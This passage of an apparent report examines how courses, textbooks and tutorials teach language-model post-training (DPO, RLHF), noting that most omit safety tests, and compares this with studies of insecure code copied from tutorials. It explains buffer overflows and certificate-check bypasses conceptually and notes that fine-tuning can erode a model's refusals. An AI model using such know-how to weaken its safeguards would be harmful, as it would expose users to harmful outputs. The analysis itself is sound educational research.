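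The chapter also covers a problem that none of the general courses' homework touched, which is how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate this situation by training a strong model on the answers of a weak one, mistakes included, to find out whether the strong model can do better than its teacher. They measure the result as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

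share recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its answers scores 76%, and the ceiling is 80%. The strong model has recovered 16 of the 20 points between the weak model's score and the ceiling, a share of 0.8. If it did no better than the weak model, the share would be zero. Xiao and Zhu report a share of about 0.8 from an experiment on 22 language tasks, but caution that the method still needs much more work.

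This section of the chapter begins with small models as a way to supervise powerful AI. Within four pages, Xiao and Zhu have turned to ways they can save computing time, such as choosing training data for a large model or answering the easy questions so that the large one runs less often. Both topics belong in a textbook, but a hurried reader might remember the whole section as a set of tips for efficiency.

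The pages on supervised fine-tuning have a more practical gap. Xiao and Zhu warn that further training can make a model forget what it learned before, and they recommend small adjustments and varied data. They discuss the loss of knowledge and general ability but don't mention that a model can lose its refusals in the same way, which is the effect that matters most to someone adapting a model that is already safe.

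On the last page of the chapter, Xiao and Zhu raise the broader worry that an AI system might reach its objective in a harmful way nobody intended. They quote a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener and urge great caution in developing and releasing AI. The chapter has no exercises, so readers don't have to run a safety evaluation. Of the four questions, the chapter covers the one about purpose well. It also describes failures that a score can miss reasonably well, but readers don't have to look for any.

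### Other current books

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a free textbook revised in public, ends its first volume with "Post-training", the last of eight chapters on how language models work. In the August 2025 draft, the chapter was called "Post-training: Instruction Tuning, Alignment, and Test-Time Compute". The shorter title may only be a convenience for the contents page, but it fits the change in Stanford's CS336, where "alignment" also disappeared from most lecture titles in 2026.

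The 2025 chapter opens with a line from Arthur C. Clarke in which an astronaut threatens to disconnect the computer Hal unless it obeys. The scene is about human control, but the first problem in the chapter is the milder, more familiar one of getting a raw language model to follow instructions. The quotation suits both subjects, and its use here links them in the same way as the lecturers who regard instruction following as a form of control.

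In August 2026, the interpretability chapter in the second volume was only about half written, and a chapter on agents was still just a title. Jurafsky and Martin release the book in pieces, so the unfinished chapters reveal little about their priorities, but the gaps affect what a lecturer can assign this year. For the same draft, they used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to suggest more exercises for various chapters. They don't say in their release notes whether any of the new exercises concerns safety.

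Nathan Lambert's book on RLHF presents post-training mainly as a way to make models more useful. In the accompanying teaching slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the slide on ChatGPT lists better format, better style and a better product as the improvements that came with RLHF. Its example is a request for help with planning a talk. This is fair as history, since ease of use was what most people noticed about ChatGPT. The book also has a chapter on over-optimization, which explains how the method fails, but someone who sees only that slide will learn just that RLHF makes chatbots pleasant to use.

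*Transformers in Action*, a practical guide for engineers, covers the training methods RLHF and DPO in a chapter called *Preference alignment and retrieval-augmented generation*. Retrieval-augmented generation means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. The chapter's stated aim is to align a model with "user intent", and both training and retrieval can serve that aim. The chapter also addresses two failures. Retrieval is meant to reduce invented facts, and a section on "group-robust" alignment concerns models that serve some groups of people worse than others. But a user's intent can be harmful, and an engineer who equates alignment with satisfying it has no obvious reason to test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

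*The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) teaches supervised fine-tuning largely as a matter of good data. According to its sample chapter, a thousand well-chosen examples will beat 10,000 mediocre ones because a model learns from whatever it is shown. Xiao and Zhu describe some evidence for this, a model that competed with much more heavily tuned ones after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. But a model trained on a thousand perfect answers about late orders could easily beat one trained on 10,000 mixed answers on a customer service benchmark and still handle harmful requests worse. The advice would help with safety too if the engineer remembered to choose some examples for that purpose.

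### Two books that begin elsewhere

Until 2020, editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook for introductory AI courses, assumed that designers give a machine its objective and the machine pursues it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig dropped that assumption in the 2020 edition. They wrote that the machine should act on people's behalf while remaining uncertain about what those people want, and should learn more about their preferences as it goes.

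This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. For example, suppose an assistant is about to buy its owner a nonrefundable ticket. It estimates that the ticket is equally likely to be worth 30 to the owner or to do 20 worth of harm. Buying at once is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, and the owner refuses if the ticket would do harm, the average rises to 0.5 × 30 = 15. An assistant that was certain the ticket was worth 5 would gain nothing by asking. The argument assumes that asking is little trouble and that owners know what is good for them.

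Standard RLHF keeps little of this uncertainty, because training optimizes the reward model's score as if it were the real objective. Combining reward models, as Xiao and Zhu recommend, partly remedies this, because disagreement among the models can reveal where the reward is doubtful. A student who had read Russell and Norvig first would be better prepared to see why such doubt matters.

Dan Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), separates safety from general capability. Many measures of safety improve as models become more capable. A larger model may give fewer false answers, for example, because it knows more. To claim progress on safety in particular, researchers need to show that a method improves safety more than the gain in capability would explain. If DPO raises a model's score on a safety test by ten points and leaves its mathematics and factual knowledge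 unchanged, that is better evidence of a safety gain than if all three scores rise by ten points. An engineer choosing between two fine-tuned models can apply this approach by testing both safety and capability.

Neither framing is prominent in the general language model courses described earlier, most of which present post-training chiefly as the step that makes a model useful. Russell and Norvig's worry about badly specified objectives appears in safety courses, such as in the UC San Diego lecture about a robot ordered to cure cancer. Their proposed remedy, a machine that stays uncertain about its objective, is harder to find. Students could still learn about it in an introductory AI course, but they would take that course months or years before fine-tuning a model and would have to connect the idea to fine-tuning themselves.

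Hendrycks's distinction is easier to turn into homework, and Ohio State's default project comes close to doing so by testing safety and ability separately. It is unknown whether the staff took the idea from Hendrycks. They may well have arrived at it independently, since anyone who sees refusals rise while mathematics scores fall will notice that safety and ability are separate.

### What instructors assign and students read

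Researchers who audit textbooks usually start from a course's book list, which doesn't show how much of each book the instructor uses. Almansoori and colleagues point out that many instructors assign only parts of a book. Students might read an early chapter that uses strcpy and never reach the later one that explains why it is dangerous. Similarly, a lecturer could assign Russell and Norvig for search algorithms and leave out everything about human objectives.

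Lecturers have used Jurafsky and Martin's post-training chapter in several ways. O'Connor (2025) put the chapter's opening on a slide in *Instructions and Alignment*, a UMass lecture that also covered dangerous medical answers and abuse. Bunescu listed the chapter as supplementary material for *Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent*, a lecture at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte that emphasised assisting users. Another language model course posted it as a reading for one lecture. An audit that recorded only the textbook's name would miss these differences.

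Taylor and Sakharkar calculated their 6.8% from the 59 examples that took user input, the only ones in which injection was possible. A better audit of alignment teaching could similarly count only the examples in which readers fine-tune a model that will talk to people, then record how many include a safety test or mention the need for one. Researchers could do this for the assigned chapters as well as for whole books. They would need some judgement, for example to decide whether a warning 30 pages away from the code counts.

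Even a perfect audit of textbooks wouldn't show how they affect students. Almansoori and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how the books affected anyone's thinking about security, and Taylor and Sakharkar's warning about copied examples is a prediction about what students will do with them. Publishers of online textbooks could find out which pages students open, which would be more informative than a reading list. But page views wouldn't show why students opened a page, since some may open the one on over-optimization only to find the DPO code.

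## Online courses, tutorials and library defaults

An engineer who has to fine-tune a model this week will probably open a tutorial instead of a textbook and reuse most of the tutorial's code. Free online material may influence defaults more than a degree does because people use it when they are choosing a method.

Copying a tutorial's settings is sensible. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that the DPO paper came out in May 2023 but that people took until about the autumn to work out which data and settings made the method succeed. Few engineers would want to repeat that search when a tutorial gives the answer in one line. But the tutorial's script also contains choices that nobody tuned, such as which benchmark to run last, and a beginner can't easily tell which choices were tuned.

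Few figures show how many people learn this way. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains the TRL training library, offers a "smol course" on fine-tuning. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 6,441 stars (users' bookmarks) and 2,288 forks (users' own copies) for it. IBM Skills Network's guided project, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with DPO & Hugging Face*, had 98 people enrolled. Neither source shows how many people finished the lessons or used the code at work.

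### A DPO exercise from start to finish

Hugging Face's smol course is for software developers who want to learn fine-tuning quickly. *Hugging Face A Smol Course* (2026), a copy of the lessons posted by a reader, lists units on instruction tuning, evaluation, preference alignment, vision models, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, but no unit dedicated to safety. The preference alignment unit teaches DPO, which Hugging Face's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes as a simpler and more stable alternative to RLHF.

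In Hugging Face's *Hands-On Exercise*, learners load Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" comparisons, which Stanford's optional CS336 homework also uses. In the sample pair, someone asks for English swear words. The preferred answer politely declines and the rejected answer lists them, so the first behavior learners see DPO used to train is refusal. The training script then takes the first 10,000 pairs in stored order without separating the helpful pairs from the harmless ones, and a learner who runs it won't know how many of each it used.

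Learners start from SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model that can already follow instructions. They set β to 0.1 and train on 16 pairs at a time for 1,000 steps. That is 16,000 pairs in total, or about 1.6 passes through the dataset, and takes an hour or two on an A100, a data-centre chip. A comment beside the number of steps reads "Sufficient for good alignment", but the script doesn't measure alignment. The script also doesn't specify a loss, so TRL uses its default, the DPO formula given earlier.

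Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists 16 numbers that TRL logs during training. Some only track the run, such as the step count and the learning rate. The most informative are probably the reward margin (the difference inside the DPO loss) and the reward accuracy (the share of pairs where the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward). The trainer calculates its metrics from answers already in the dataset, without having the model write any. Reward accuracy could therefore keep rising while the model became more willing to help with dangerous requests that the dataset doesn't cover.

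These numbers can confuse the people who rely on them. In *DPO*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user reported that the reward had risen to 15 for preferred answers and fallen to −35 for rejected ones, and asked what that meant. If β was 0.1, a reward of −35 is a log-ratio of −350, so the rejected answers were e³⁵⁰ times less likely under the trained model than under the frozen copy. Such a large drift is a good reason to stop and read what the model now writes, even though a margin of 50 puts the loss at practically zero and looks like complete success on a chart.

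In the final evaluation, under the heading "DPO Model Alignment Test", learners read their model's answers to questions about how to handle a disagreement with a friend, how to learn programming, how to be more productive at work and what to do if they see someone being bullied. Most chat models would answer these questions acceptably with or without the training. Learners don't ask for anything the model should refuse, such as the swear words from the sample pair.

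They then enter the model on a public leaderboard. In Hugging Face's *Submit your final project!*, the text promises tasks that cover "both helpfulness and safety aspects of alignment". The command underneath runs three benchmarks:

- TruthfulQA, on whether a model repeats common misconceptions
- HellaSwag, on choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene
- ARC, on school science questions

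TruthfulQA is arguably a safety test, because a false belief about medicine can hurt someone. But it doesn't measure whether a model will help a person who wants to cause harm, so a learner could top this leaderboard with a model that refuses nothing. The first unit's leaderboard is even narrower. According to Hugging Face's *Submit your final project!* page for that unit, learners test their instruction-tuned models only on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark.

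Some people have kept the exercise's choices almost unchanged. The script's placeholder name for the finished model is "your-username/smollm3-dpo-aligned", with the comment "Change this!" At least three users changed the username and kept the rest of the name: timdef (*smollm3-dpo-aligned*), avyukth (*smollm3-dpo-aligned*) and robbiemu (*Model Card for smollm3-dpo-aligned*). timdef's model description lists the same starting model and dataset as the exercise and reports no evaluation. robbiemu's includes charts of training loss and reward accuracy. All three models may be homework that nobody intended to deploy, so they are evidence that people copy the recipe, but not that they do so at work.

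### Other free courses and guides

Hugging Face gives better advice in *Evaluation*, a page from its longer course on language models. The page teaches engineers to keep a set of tests for their own field and to ask which errors would be most problematic. The retailer's graduate might well have thought of a safety test after reading that. However, the worked example evaluates a medical model on up to 40 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects, such as anatomy, and doesn't include a patient asking for advice. The page does warn that public arenas, where people vote for the better of two chatbots, focus more on helpfulness than safety.

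DeepLearning.AI, the education company founded by Andrew Ng, released *Post-training of LLMs* (2025) as a short course with Banghua Zhu of the University of Washington. The lessons listed in *Quick Guide & Tips* include 73 minutes of video on SFT, DPO and online reinforcement learning, plus a graded quiz, and none has safety in its title. Learners use DPO to change a small model's identity by marking "I'm your assistant" as the bad answer and "I'm your AI assistant" as the good one. The exercise teaches the method clearly because it shows that DPO pushes a model towards whichever answers the learner marks as good. It also presents DPO only as a way to customise a product.

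A longer DeepLearning.AI course, *Fine-tuning & RL for LLMs*, has 43 videos by Sharon Zhou of AMD. Its first module includes a four-minute video on safety and security, which uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a variant of RLHF in which a model supplies the judgements. In the introduction, Ng recommends fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to developers who want their applications "to work better".

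Some free lessons include safety checks. In *Week 3 lab*, a DeepLearning.AI forum thread, a learner wanted to update a course notebook to lighteval, Hugging Face's benchmarking tool. Someone replied that the notebook's only metric was a toxicity scorer and that a benchmarking tool was probably the wrong replacement. A copy of the smol course on GitHub also has an *Evaluation* module that lists checks for harmful outputs, bias and toxic content alongside task performance. Whether an engineer finds a lesson with safety checks could depend on which lesson comes up first in a search.

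DeepLearning.AI has also offered separate short courses on red-teaming and on the quality and safety of language model applications. As in universities, safety is an elective for people who already want it. Clawdemy, an independent site with a course modelled on CS336, is more explicit about the exclusion. In its *References* for the lesson on SFT and RLHF, "contested debates about alignment and safety are out of scope". That is a reasonable limit for a technical primer, although testing whether a model still refuses dangerous requests is hardly contested. Clawdemy then recommends TRL's documentation as the fastest way to compare the methods in code.

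| Material | Stated purpose | Score that decides success | Safety part | Search for other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, DPO exercise | A model aligned with people's preferences | Three benchmarks on a leaderboard | Refusals in the data, but no test with harmful requests | Four ordinary questions |
| Hugging Face, evaluation page | Measure a fine-tuned model | Accuracy on chosen benchmarks | None in the worked example | Recommended |
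| *Post-training of LLMs* | Adapt models to tasks and behaviours | A graded quiz | None among the lesson titles | None among the lesson titles |
| Hugging Face, TRL guide to DPO | Fit a model to preference data | No final test; loss and reward metrics | None | None |

The smol course exercise is the hardest of these to classify. Its data would suit an oversight tool, and its author evidently thought safety belonged in the evaluation. But learners compete on scores suited to a capability tool, and they will see those scores improve. Lambert tells students that popular benchmarks reflect the training practices of their time, but in this exercise the benchmarks suit a different goal from the data.

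### Tracing faults from the web into software

Security researchers have searched finished software for copied code on a scale that nobody seems to have attempted for fine-tuning scripts. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They extracted 3,834 distinct pieces of Android code that used security functions. Reviewers labelled 1,360 of them secure or insecure by hand, and a classifier trained on those labels then marked 1,161 pieces of the full set, about 30%, as insecure.

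The team then searched 1.3 million free Android apps. The apps were in compiled form, so the team converted both apps and snippets into graphs of how data moves through each function. They counted a match only when the graphs were very similar and the fixed values and calls to security functions were the same. They found at least one security snippet in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet.

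Most of this comes from one snippet, which appeared in 180,388 apps, about nine-tenths of those with a match. An app normally checks a server's certificate to make sure it has reached the right server. This snippet replaces the check with empty functions, so an attacker can pose as the server. Empty functions have no data flow to compare, so Fischer and colleagues matched these functions by name alone. But Java requires those names in any such check, so a developer who left the functions empty without ever visiting Stack Overflow would match too. The remaining insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4%. This is a safer estimate of copying, though it is quoted much less often.

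The direction of copying is also uncertain. Nearly all the matching apps contained code from a question, while only 40,786 contained code from an answer. People who ask questions usually post code they already have, so some of it may have been copied from an app to Stack Overflow. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that a third source could have supplied both. They think Stack Overflow is the likely origin because snippets with more views appeared in more apps, but a common mistake would also attract more views.

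They found that insecure snippets with a warning in the comments appeared in apps more often than those without one, and the empty certificate check had warnings. Warnings don't necessarily encourage copying, since popular posts probably attract more critics as well as more copiers. But the warnings clearly didn't stop people from copying insecure code, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix tutorials by adding a cautionary sentence.

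For *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017), Unruh, Shastry and colleagues ran six Google searches that a beginner in PHP, a programming language for websites, might try, and read the top five results for each. Nine of these 30 tutorials contained a security hole. Six allowed SQL injection and three allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in another visitor's browser.

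The researchers turned each flawed example into a template that kept its structure but ignored variable names, so they could find copies with changed details. They searched 64,415 open-source PHP projects and checked the 820 matches by hand. Of these, 117 were vulnerable, and eight were exact replicas of code from one tutorial on Google's first page of results.

The eight replicas are the best evidence of copying in either study. The other 109 are weaker evidence, because the templates could be as short as two lines, and two programmers can easily write the same two lines independently. One template from an SQL example matched an unrelated flaw in code that opens image files. The search covered only public PHP projects and would have missed a copy with a new line inserted in the middle. It could therefore have overcounted or undercounted copies, so it can't show how common copying is. An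 experiment that gives developers different documentation for the same task avoids much of this uncertainty, because the researchers know what each person read.

### Do tools change habits more than lessons do?

Developers may also have started writing safer code because their tools changed, regardless of what they were taught. For example, the C function `gets` reads a line of input without limiting its length, so even a careful programmer can't use it safely. The C standards committee removed it from the 2011 edition of the standard. *The C Programming Language* mentions `gets` without describing its security flaw, but a student who tries the function with a compiler set to a recent standard will usually see an error or a warning.

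Compilers can't treat strcpy the same way, since it has safe uses. Microsoft's compiler warns about it and suggests a replacement that takes the size of the destination. Programmers who never took a security course see the warning too, but they can silence it with one line, and tutorials often include that line so that their examples compile cleanly.

Frameworks such as Django, a Python toolkit for websites, make it convenient to query a database safely. Programmers describe the records they want, and the framework builds the parameterized query. Someone who has never heard of SQL injection can use Django for years and rarely write code that allows it.

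Unruh and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. In the least popular projects, about 30% of the matches were vulnerable, compared with 7% and 9% in the two more popular groups. They noticed that the popular projects widely used PDO and MySQLi, newer PHP interfaces that support parameterized queries. The pattern is less consistent when measured per project, with about 1.9 vulnerabilities for every 1,000 projects in the least popular group, 2.2 in the middle group and 0.3 in the most popular. Popular projects also have more experienced contributors and more reviewers, so the interfaces may not explain the whole difference. Both interfaces still allow a programmer to insert user input directly into a command.

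A poor default can spread faults just as efficiently. A programmer who requests "AES" from Java's encryption library and specifies nothing else typically gets a mode called ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. Nothing in that short call gives the programmer reason to suspect a problem. Fischer and colleagues found that 18,000 apps contained the same snippet using AES in ECB mode.

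Safe defaults protect software only if developers leave them on. Spring Security, a Java framework, protects websites by default against forged requests, in which one site makes a visitor's browser act on another site without permission. Crick and colleagues describe a study of Stack Overflow posts in which every accepted answer about errors from this protection recommended turning it off. One grateful user had "no idea why it was enabled by default". A lesson on forged requests would have given that user a reason to look for another fix.

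It is hard to rank tools above lessons on this evidence, because textbook authors also warned readers about `gets` more than about most other unsafe functions, so its decline can't be credited to the standard alone. Tools probably do more for people who would otherwise never think about the danger, while lessons matter more when a safe default interferes with what someone is trying to do.

### A safety check inside a training library

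Nothing in a training library is as plainly wrong as C's gets function. DPO trains a model on the preferences its user supplies, and deleting it would remove a way of teaching refusals. A warning would be easier to justify. When someone starts to fine-tune a chat model without a safety test, the library could warn that the model's refusals may weaken. But people training a model on mathematics might see the warning so often that they learn to ignore it.

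The closest equivalent to a parameterized query would be a short safety evaluation that runs unless the user turns it off. The trainer could send the model a fixed set of dangerous requests and a set of harmless ones that sound similar, before and after training, and report how its responses changed. DPO suits this well because, according to Hugging Face, TRL's trainer uses the model's state before training as the reference unless the user supplies another, so the comparison wouldn't require downloading an extra model.

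It would still need something to judge the answers, and a good judge can be expensive, like the one in CS336's optional homework. Passing a small set of prompts is also weak evidence of safety. A model that complied with 3% of dangerous requests would have about a 5% chance of refusing all of a random 100. Developers might stop looking for problems after a clean result, and a model trained on the published prompts could pass without being safer.

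TRL's DPO trainer doesn't test a model's safety by default. It has no default evaluation dataset or custom metrics, although users can add both. The *TRL documentation* lists community tutorials for further help, but many of practitioners' default habits begin in such tutorials. The *SafeTune* library combines training with safety tests, but a developer has to care enough about safety to choose it.

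Companies that fine-tune models on their own computers can more easily make safety checks automatic. In 2025, according to the guide to its fine-tuning service, OpenAI ran safety tests on customers' finished models and could block any that failed. The tests ran whether or not the customer had learned about safety evaluation. The retailer's graduate, who downloaded an open model and trained it with a free library, would not have had this protection.

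A smaller change would be to record whether anyone had tested a model's safety. The model descriptions from timdef and robbiemu have the same layout and the same sample question about a time machine, evidently because TRL fills in a template when training ends. Adding a line for safety results to this template would take almost no work, and people deciding whether to use a model could see when its developer had left the line blank.

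## Comparing students' code with their instructors' code

People rarely record which website they copied code from. University courses are easier to study because researchers know who taught the students and can often download the code the instructor handed out. In 2020 Almansoori and colleagues compared students' code with instructors' code in computer systems courses at 16 of the top 20 US programmes. Their study is still the closest direct test of whether taught habits appear in students' work, and few other studies have made this comparison, even in security. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Teaching of Security Concepts in Programming Courses* (2024) lists three studies that identified gaps in students' knowledge, only one of which examined code from both students and instructors.

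### How a buffer overflow works

Most of the functions in the study are dangerous because they can cause a buffer overflow. Two lines of C are enough to create one:

```
char name[8];
strcpy(name, typed);
```

The first line reserves eight bytes of memory, called a buffer. The second copies the user's input into the buffer. "Ana" needs four bytes, one for each letter and one for the zero that marks the end of the text. "Christopher" needs 12. Since strcpy copies until it reaches the zero, the last four bytes go into the memory just after the buffer.

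The damage depends on what that memory holds. While a function runs, the computer usually keeps the function's variables near a return address, the location where the program continues when the function ends. An attacker who works out the distance between them can type an input of exactly the right length to replace the return address, making the program jump to instructions the attacker chose.

As with the textbook examples, strcpy is harmless when it copies fixed text that fits. Even a safer function can fail if the programmer misunderstands it. One student used strncpy, which takes a limit on how much to copy, but set the limit to the length of the user's input instead of the size of the buffer, so a longer input raised the limit and could still overflow the buffer.

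### Who wrote which lines

Almansoori and colleagues dropped four of the top 20 universities. MIT and Columbia didn't teach the course in C or C++, and the researchers found no matching course at Princeton or Illinois. They took instructors' code from course websites and students' code from GitHub, where they found 295 relevant repositories belonging to 253 students. They also asked instructors for unpublished code. Four replied, but none would share their solutions, even after the researchers promised to keep the code private. The instructors feared a leak and said they had written the code without security in mind.

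Students often begin an assignment from a skeleton, a partly finished program that the instructor supplies, so one file can contain work by both. The researchers assumed that students write different code from one another, so if a file or any block of ten lines appeared in more than one student's repository, they attributed it to the instructor. They chose ten lines because that length worked best at one university where they had labelled every line by hand. In total, they attributed 567,342 lines to students and 193,239 to instructors.

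The rule can misattribute code in two ways. If only one student in the sample posted a particular skeleton, the instructor's lines count as the student's. If two students copied the same answer from a website, their lines count as the instructor's. Both mistakes tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are. At five of the universities no instructors' code was public, so everything attributed to instructors there came from students' repositories.

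The researchers then ran Flawfinder, a free scanner that searches C and C++ code for the names of risky functions. It is less accurate than more elaborate tools, but it works on code fragments that don't compile, which included many of these. The researchers ignored its milder warnings and kept 12 functions or families of functions. A flag means that the code contains a risky function, but the code may not be vulnerable.

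### What the scanner found

Flawfinder flagged about 22 uses per thousand lines in the instructors' code and 5.5 in the students'. The table gives the counts for five common functions and for gets.

| Function | Students' uses | Instructors' uses |
|---|---|---|
| atoi | 738 | 1,099 |
| strcpy | 693 | 1,011 |
| strcat | 692 | 361 |
| sprintf and vsprintf | 442 | 908 |
| memcpy | 335 | 392 |
| gets | 7 | 2 |

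A skeleton often handles the input and output, where these functions are most useful, and leaves the student to write the logic in between, so instructors could have a rate four times as high without being four times as careless. Their rate also varies widely where there is little code. At one university it reached 236 per thousand lines, but this was based on only about 700 lines.

Almansoori and colleagues picked 20 strcpy calls at random from each group and read the surrounding code to find out how many flags were real dangers. They judged eight calls in each group exploitable. They judged another eight of the instructors' calls safe, compared with six of the students'. With only 20 calls sampled per group, the true exploitable share in each could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, so the equal counts don't establish that the two groups' calls are equally dangerous.

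The 1,704 uses of strcpy compare with only nine of gets, which textbooks warn about and the C standard has dropped. But students can avoid gets without knowing why they should. In *Identifying Gaps in the Secure Programming Knowledge and Skills of Students*, Lam, Fang and colleagues (2022) watched 21 students who had taken computer systems solve five short C problems. Eleven either didn't recognise gets or didn't know it was unsafe. Nine of the 11 came from UCSD, where the first version of the test offered gets as one of two possible answers, so the problem may have led some of them to choose it.

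### What the similarity score measures

Almansoori and colleagues wanted to know whether students used the same unsafe functions as their own instructors. For each university they made two lists of counts, S for students and I for instructors, with one number per function. They compared the lists with the cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two lists have the same proportions:

similarity = (S · I) / (‖S‖ × ‖I‖)

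S · I means multiplying the two counts for each function and adding up the results. ‖S‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in S. Because counts can't be negative, the score runs from 0, when the groups share no functions, to 1, when they use functions in identical proportions.

Suppose students call strcpy 30 times and atoi 10 times, while instructors call them 300 and 100 times. Then S · I is 30 × 300 + 10 × 100 = 10,000. ‖S‖ is about 31.6 and ‖I‖ is about 316, and their product is also 10,000, so the score is 1 even though the instructors call each function ten times as often. If the students had called strcpy 10 times and atoi 30 times, with the same total of 40 calls, S · I would be 6,000 and the score would be 0.6.

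Six universities scored above 0.9, but the researchers set two of them aside because they had too little instructors' code. The other four, which the study identifies only by number, were far apart in how often students and instructors used unsafe functions:

| University | Similarity | Students' flags per 1,000 lines | Instructors' flags per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.98 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
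| U5 | 0.95 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| U11 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| U12 | 0.99 | 2.8 | 28.9 |

U12 has the highest score, 0.99. The score is high because students and instructors both used atoi, which turns text into a number, much more than anything else. But the students used the five most dangerous kinds of function (strcpy, strcat, sprintf, system and gets) only once in total, while their instructors used them 70 times. The students had mostly avoided their instructors' worst habits, though a reader who saw only the score would probably assume they had picked them up.

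A few students can also determine a university's score, because it adds everyone's code together and the heaviest users of dangerous functions affect it most. At U8, the 14 students averaged 17 uses of the most dangerous functions, but the median was zero, so at least half used none or almost none.

### Would another university's instructors match as well?

A high score is hard to interpret without knowing how well students match instructors who never taught them. C programmers everywhere use strcpy and atoi, so two unrelated groups could score well. Almansoori and colleagues didn't compare students with instructors at other universities. If students matched those instructors just as closely, the match with their own instructors would not be evidence of influence.

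Their paper lists the three most common functions for each group, which is enough for a rough check. Among the 11 universities with enough code from instructors, students score about 0.68 on average against their own instructors and 0.44 against those at the other ten. (The published scores average 0.79 because they include the less common functions.) Students therefore seem to resemble their own instructors more, with some exceptions. For example, U7's instructors score about 0.99 with U1's students but only 0.52 with their own.

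The extra similarity could come from the assignments. If an exercise involves joining pieces of text, both the skeleton and the student's answer are likely to contain strcat, whatever the instructor said about it. The researchers saw something similar at U9, where students used none of the most dangerous functions and the projects, which covered pointers, caches and memory allocation, didn't call for them. A function that the assignment practically forces on a student isn't a default technique, and the study can't separate these uses from the ones students chose freely.

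Almansoori and colleagues wrote that their analysis could not establish causation, but they thought instructors probably did influence students' code, because the scores and rates varied so much between universities. This variation is evidence against the idea that all C programmers write alike, but it doesn't separate the influence of instructors from that of assignments, which also differ between universities.

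Students and instructors may also draw on the same outside sources. Students interviewed by Lam and colleagues could search the web, and at least four of the 21 copied answers from forums or documentation examples. One looked up strcat, noticed strcpy in the same example and used that. Almansoori, Lam and colleagues (2023) analysed the same interviews in *Towards Finding the Missing Pieces to Teach Secure Programming Skills to Students* and counted 17 students who used at least one unsafe function. Two of the students who had taken a security course first wrote gets and only later remembered that it was dangerous, one of them after recalling that the exercise was about secure coding.

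The 2020 study gives a small hint that practical teaching helps. At four universities, students exploited a buffer overflow themselves in a lab. Students at three of them rarely or never used the most dangerous functions, but those at the fourth, U1, used them more than almost anyone. Almansoori and colleagues couldn't explain the exception. The details of U7's assignments weren't public, so the low counts there may also reflect what students had to build.

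The sample is also a problem because students who post their coursework may not be typical. Some universities discourage posting it, and those who do it anyway may be better programmers than their classmates, prouder of their code, more eager to impress employers, or just less worried about the rules.

### Repeating the study for machine learning

No published study appears to have compared students' machine learning projects with their instructors' code for safety evaluations or preference training. *Identifying Common Errors in Open-Ended Machine Learning Projects*, the closest work, examined ordinary mistakes in 19 final projects by 63 students and found that misuse of test data was among the most common.

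*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the scale of the security study. The researchers scanned 107,603 public notebooks, which mix code with notes and results, for data leakage. Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences training, or when someone reuses the same test data so often that the score stops being independent. Their program flagged 33.0% of the 7,576 notebooks containing homework or assignments and 16.2% of the 1,157 tutorials. In a check on about 100 notebooks, nearly all its warnings were correct, but it missed about a third of the problems. It flagged students' work about twice as often as teaching material, the reverse of the pattern for unsafe functions. But the researchers didn't match students to the tutorials they had used, so we can't tell from these figures whether anyone copied a mistake.

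A paired study could start with courses that publish their assignment templates, such as CS336 at Stanford and CSE 5525 at Ohio State. Researchers could remove the template code from each student's repository, which would be more reliable than guessing who wrote what from repeated ten-line blocks. They would then record whether the student trained a model on preferences and whether the student tested it for harmful behaviour.

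Set assignments would reveal little about students' defaults. The default project in CSE 5525 (2026) supplies scripts and settings, requires a particular dataset for supervised fine-tuning and has students train with DPO, so finding those two steps in a repository would show only that the student had done the assignment. Students choose whether to complete Stanford's optional safety supplement, but those who do probably already cared about safety. A later project would be more informative if the student chose the model, the method and the tests.

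Counting safety tests is harder than counting calls to strcpy. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) did a similar search for projects that used any of 13 software libraries for detecting or reducing bias. Searching for the libraries' names returned 1,885 repositories. The team analysed the structure of the code to check that it called the library, removed false matches by hand, and excluded real-world projects with a single contributor. Of the 204 repositories that remained, about 71% were for learning or exploration, though the last exclusion must have raised that share. A search for safety benchmarks would probably produce as many false matches, and would miss a student who typed 20 dangerous requests into a list and read the answers.

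The analysis should compare students' code with that of instructors who didn't teach them, a comparison the security study left out. It could also use changes within a course. For example, Stanford required RLHF in CS336 in 2024 and made preference training optional in 2025. Suppose the share of students who used preference training in later projects fell from 40% for the 2024 class to 25% for the 2025 class at Stanford, and from 35% to 30% at a university that kept its homework unchanged. The general trend would account for five points of Stanford's 15-point fall, leaving ten that the new homework might explain. This assumes that the two universities would otherwise have followed the same trend.

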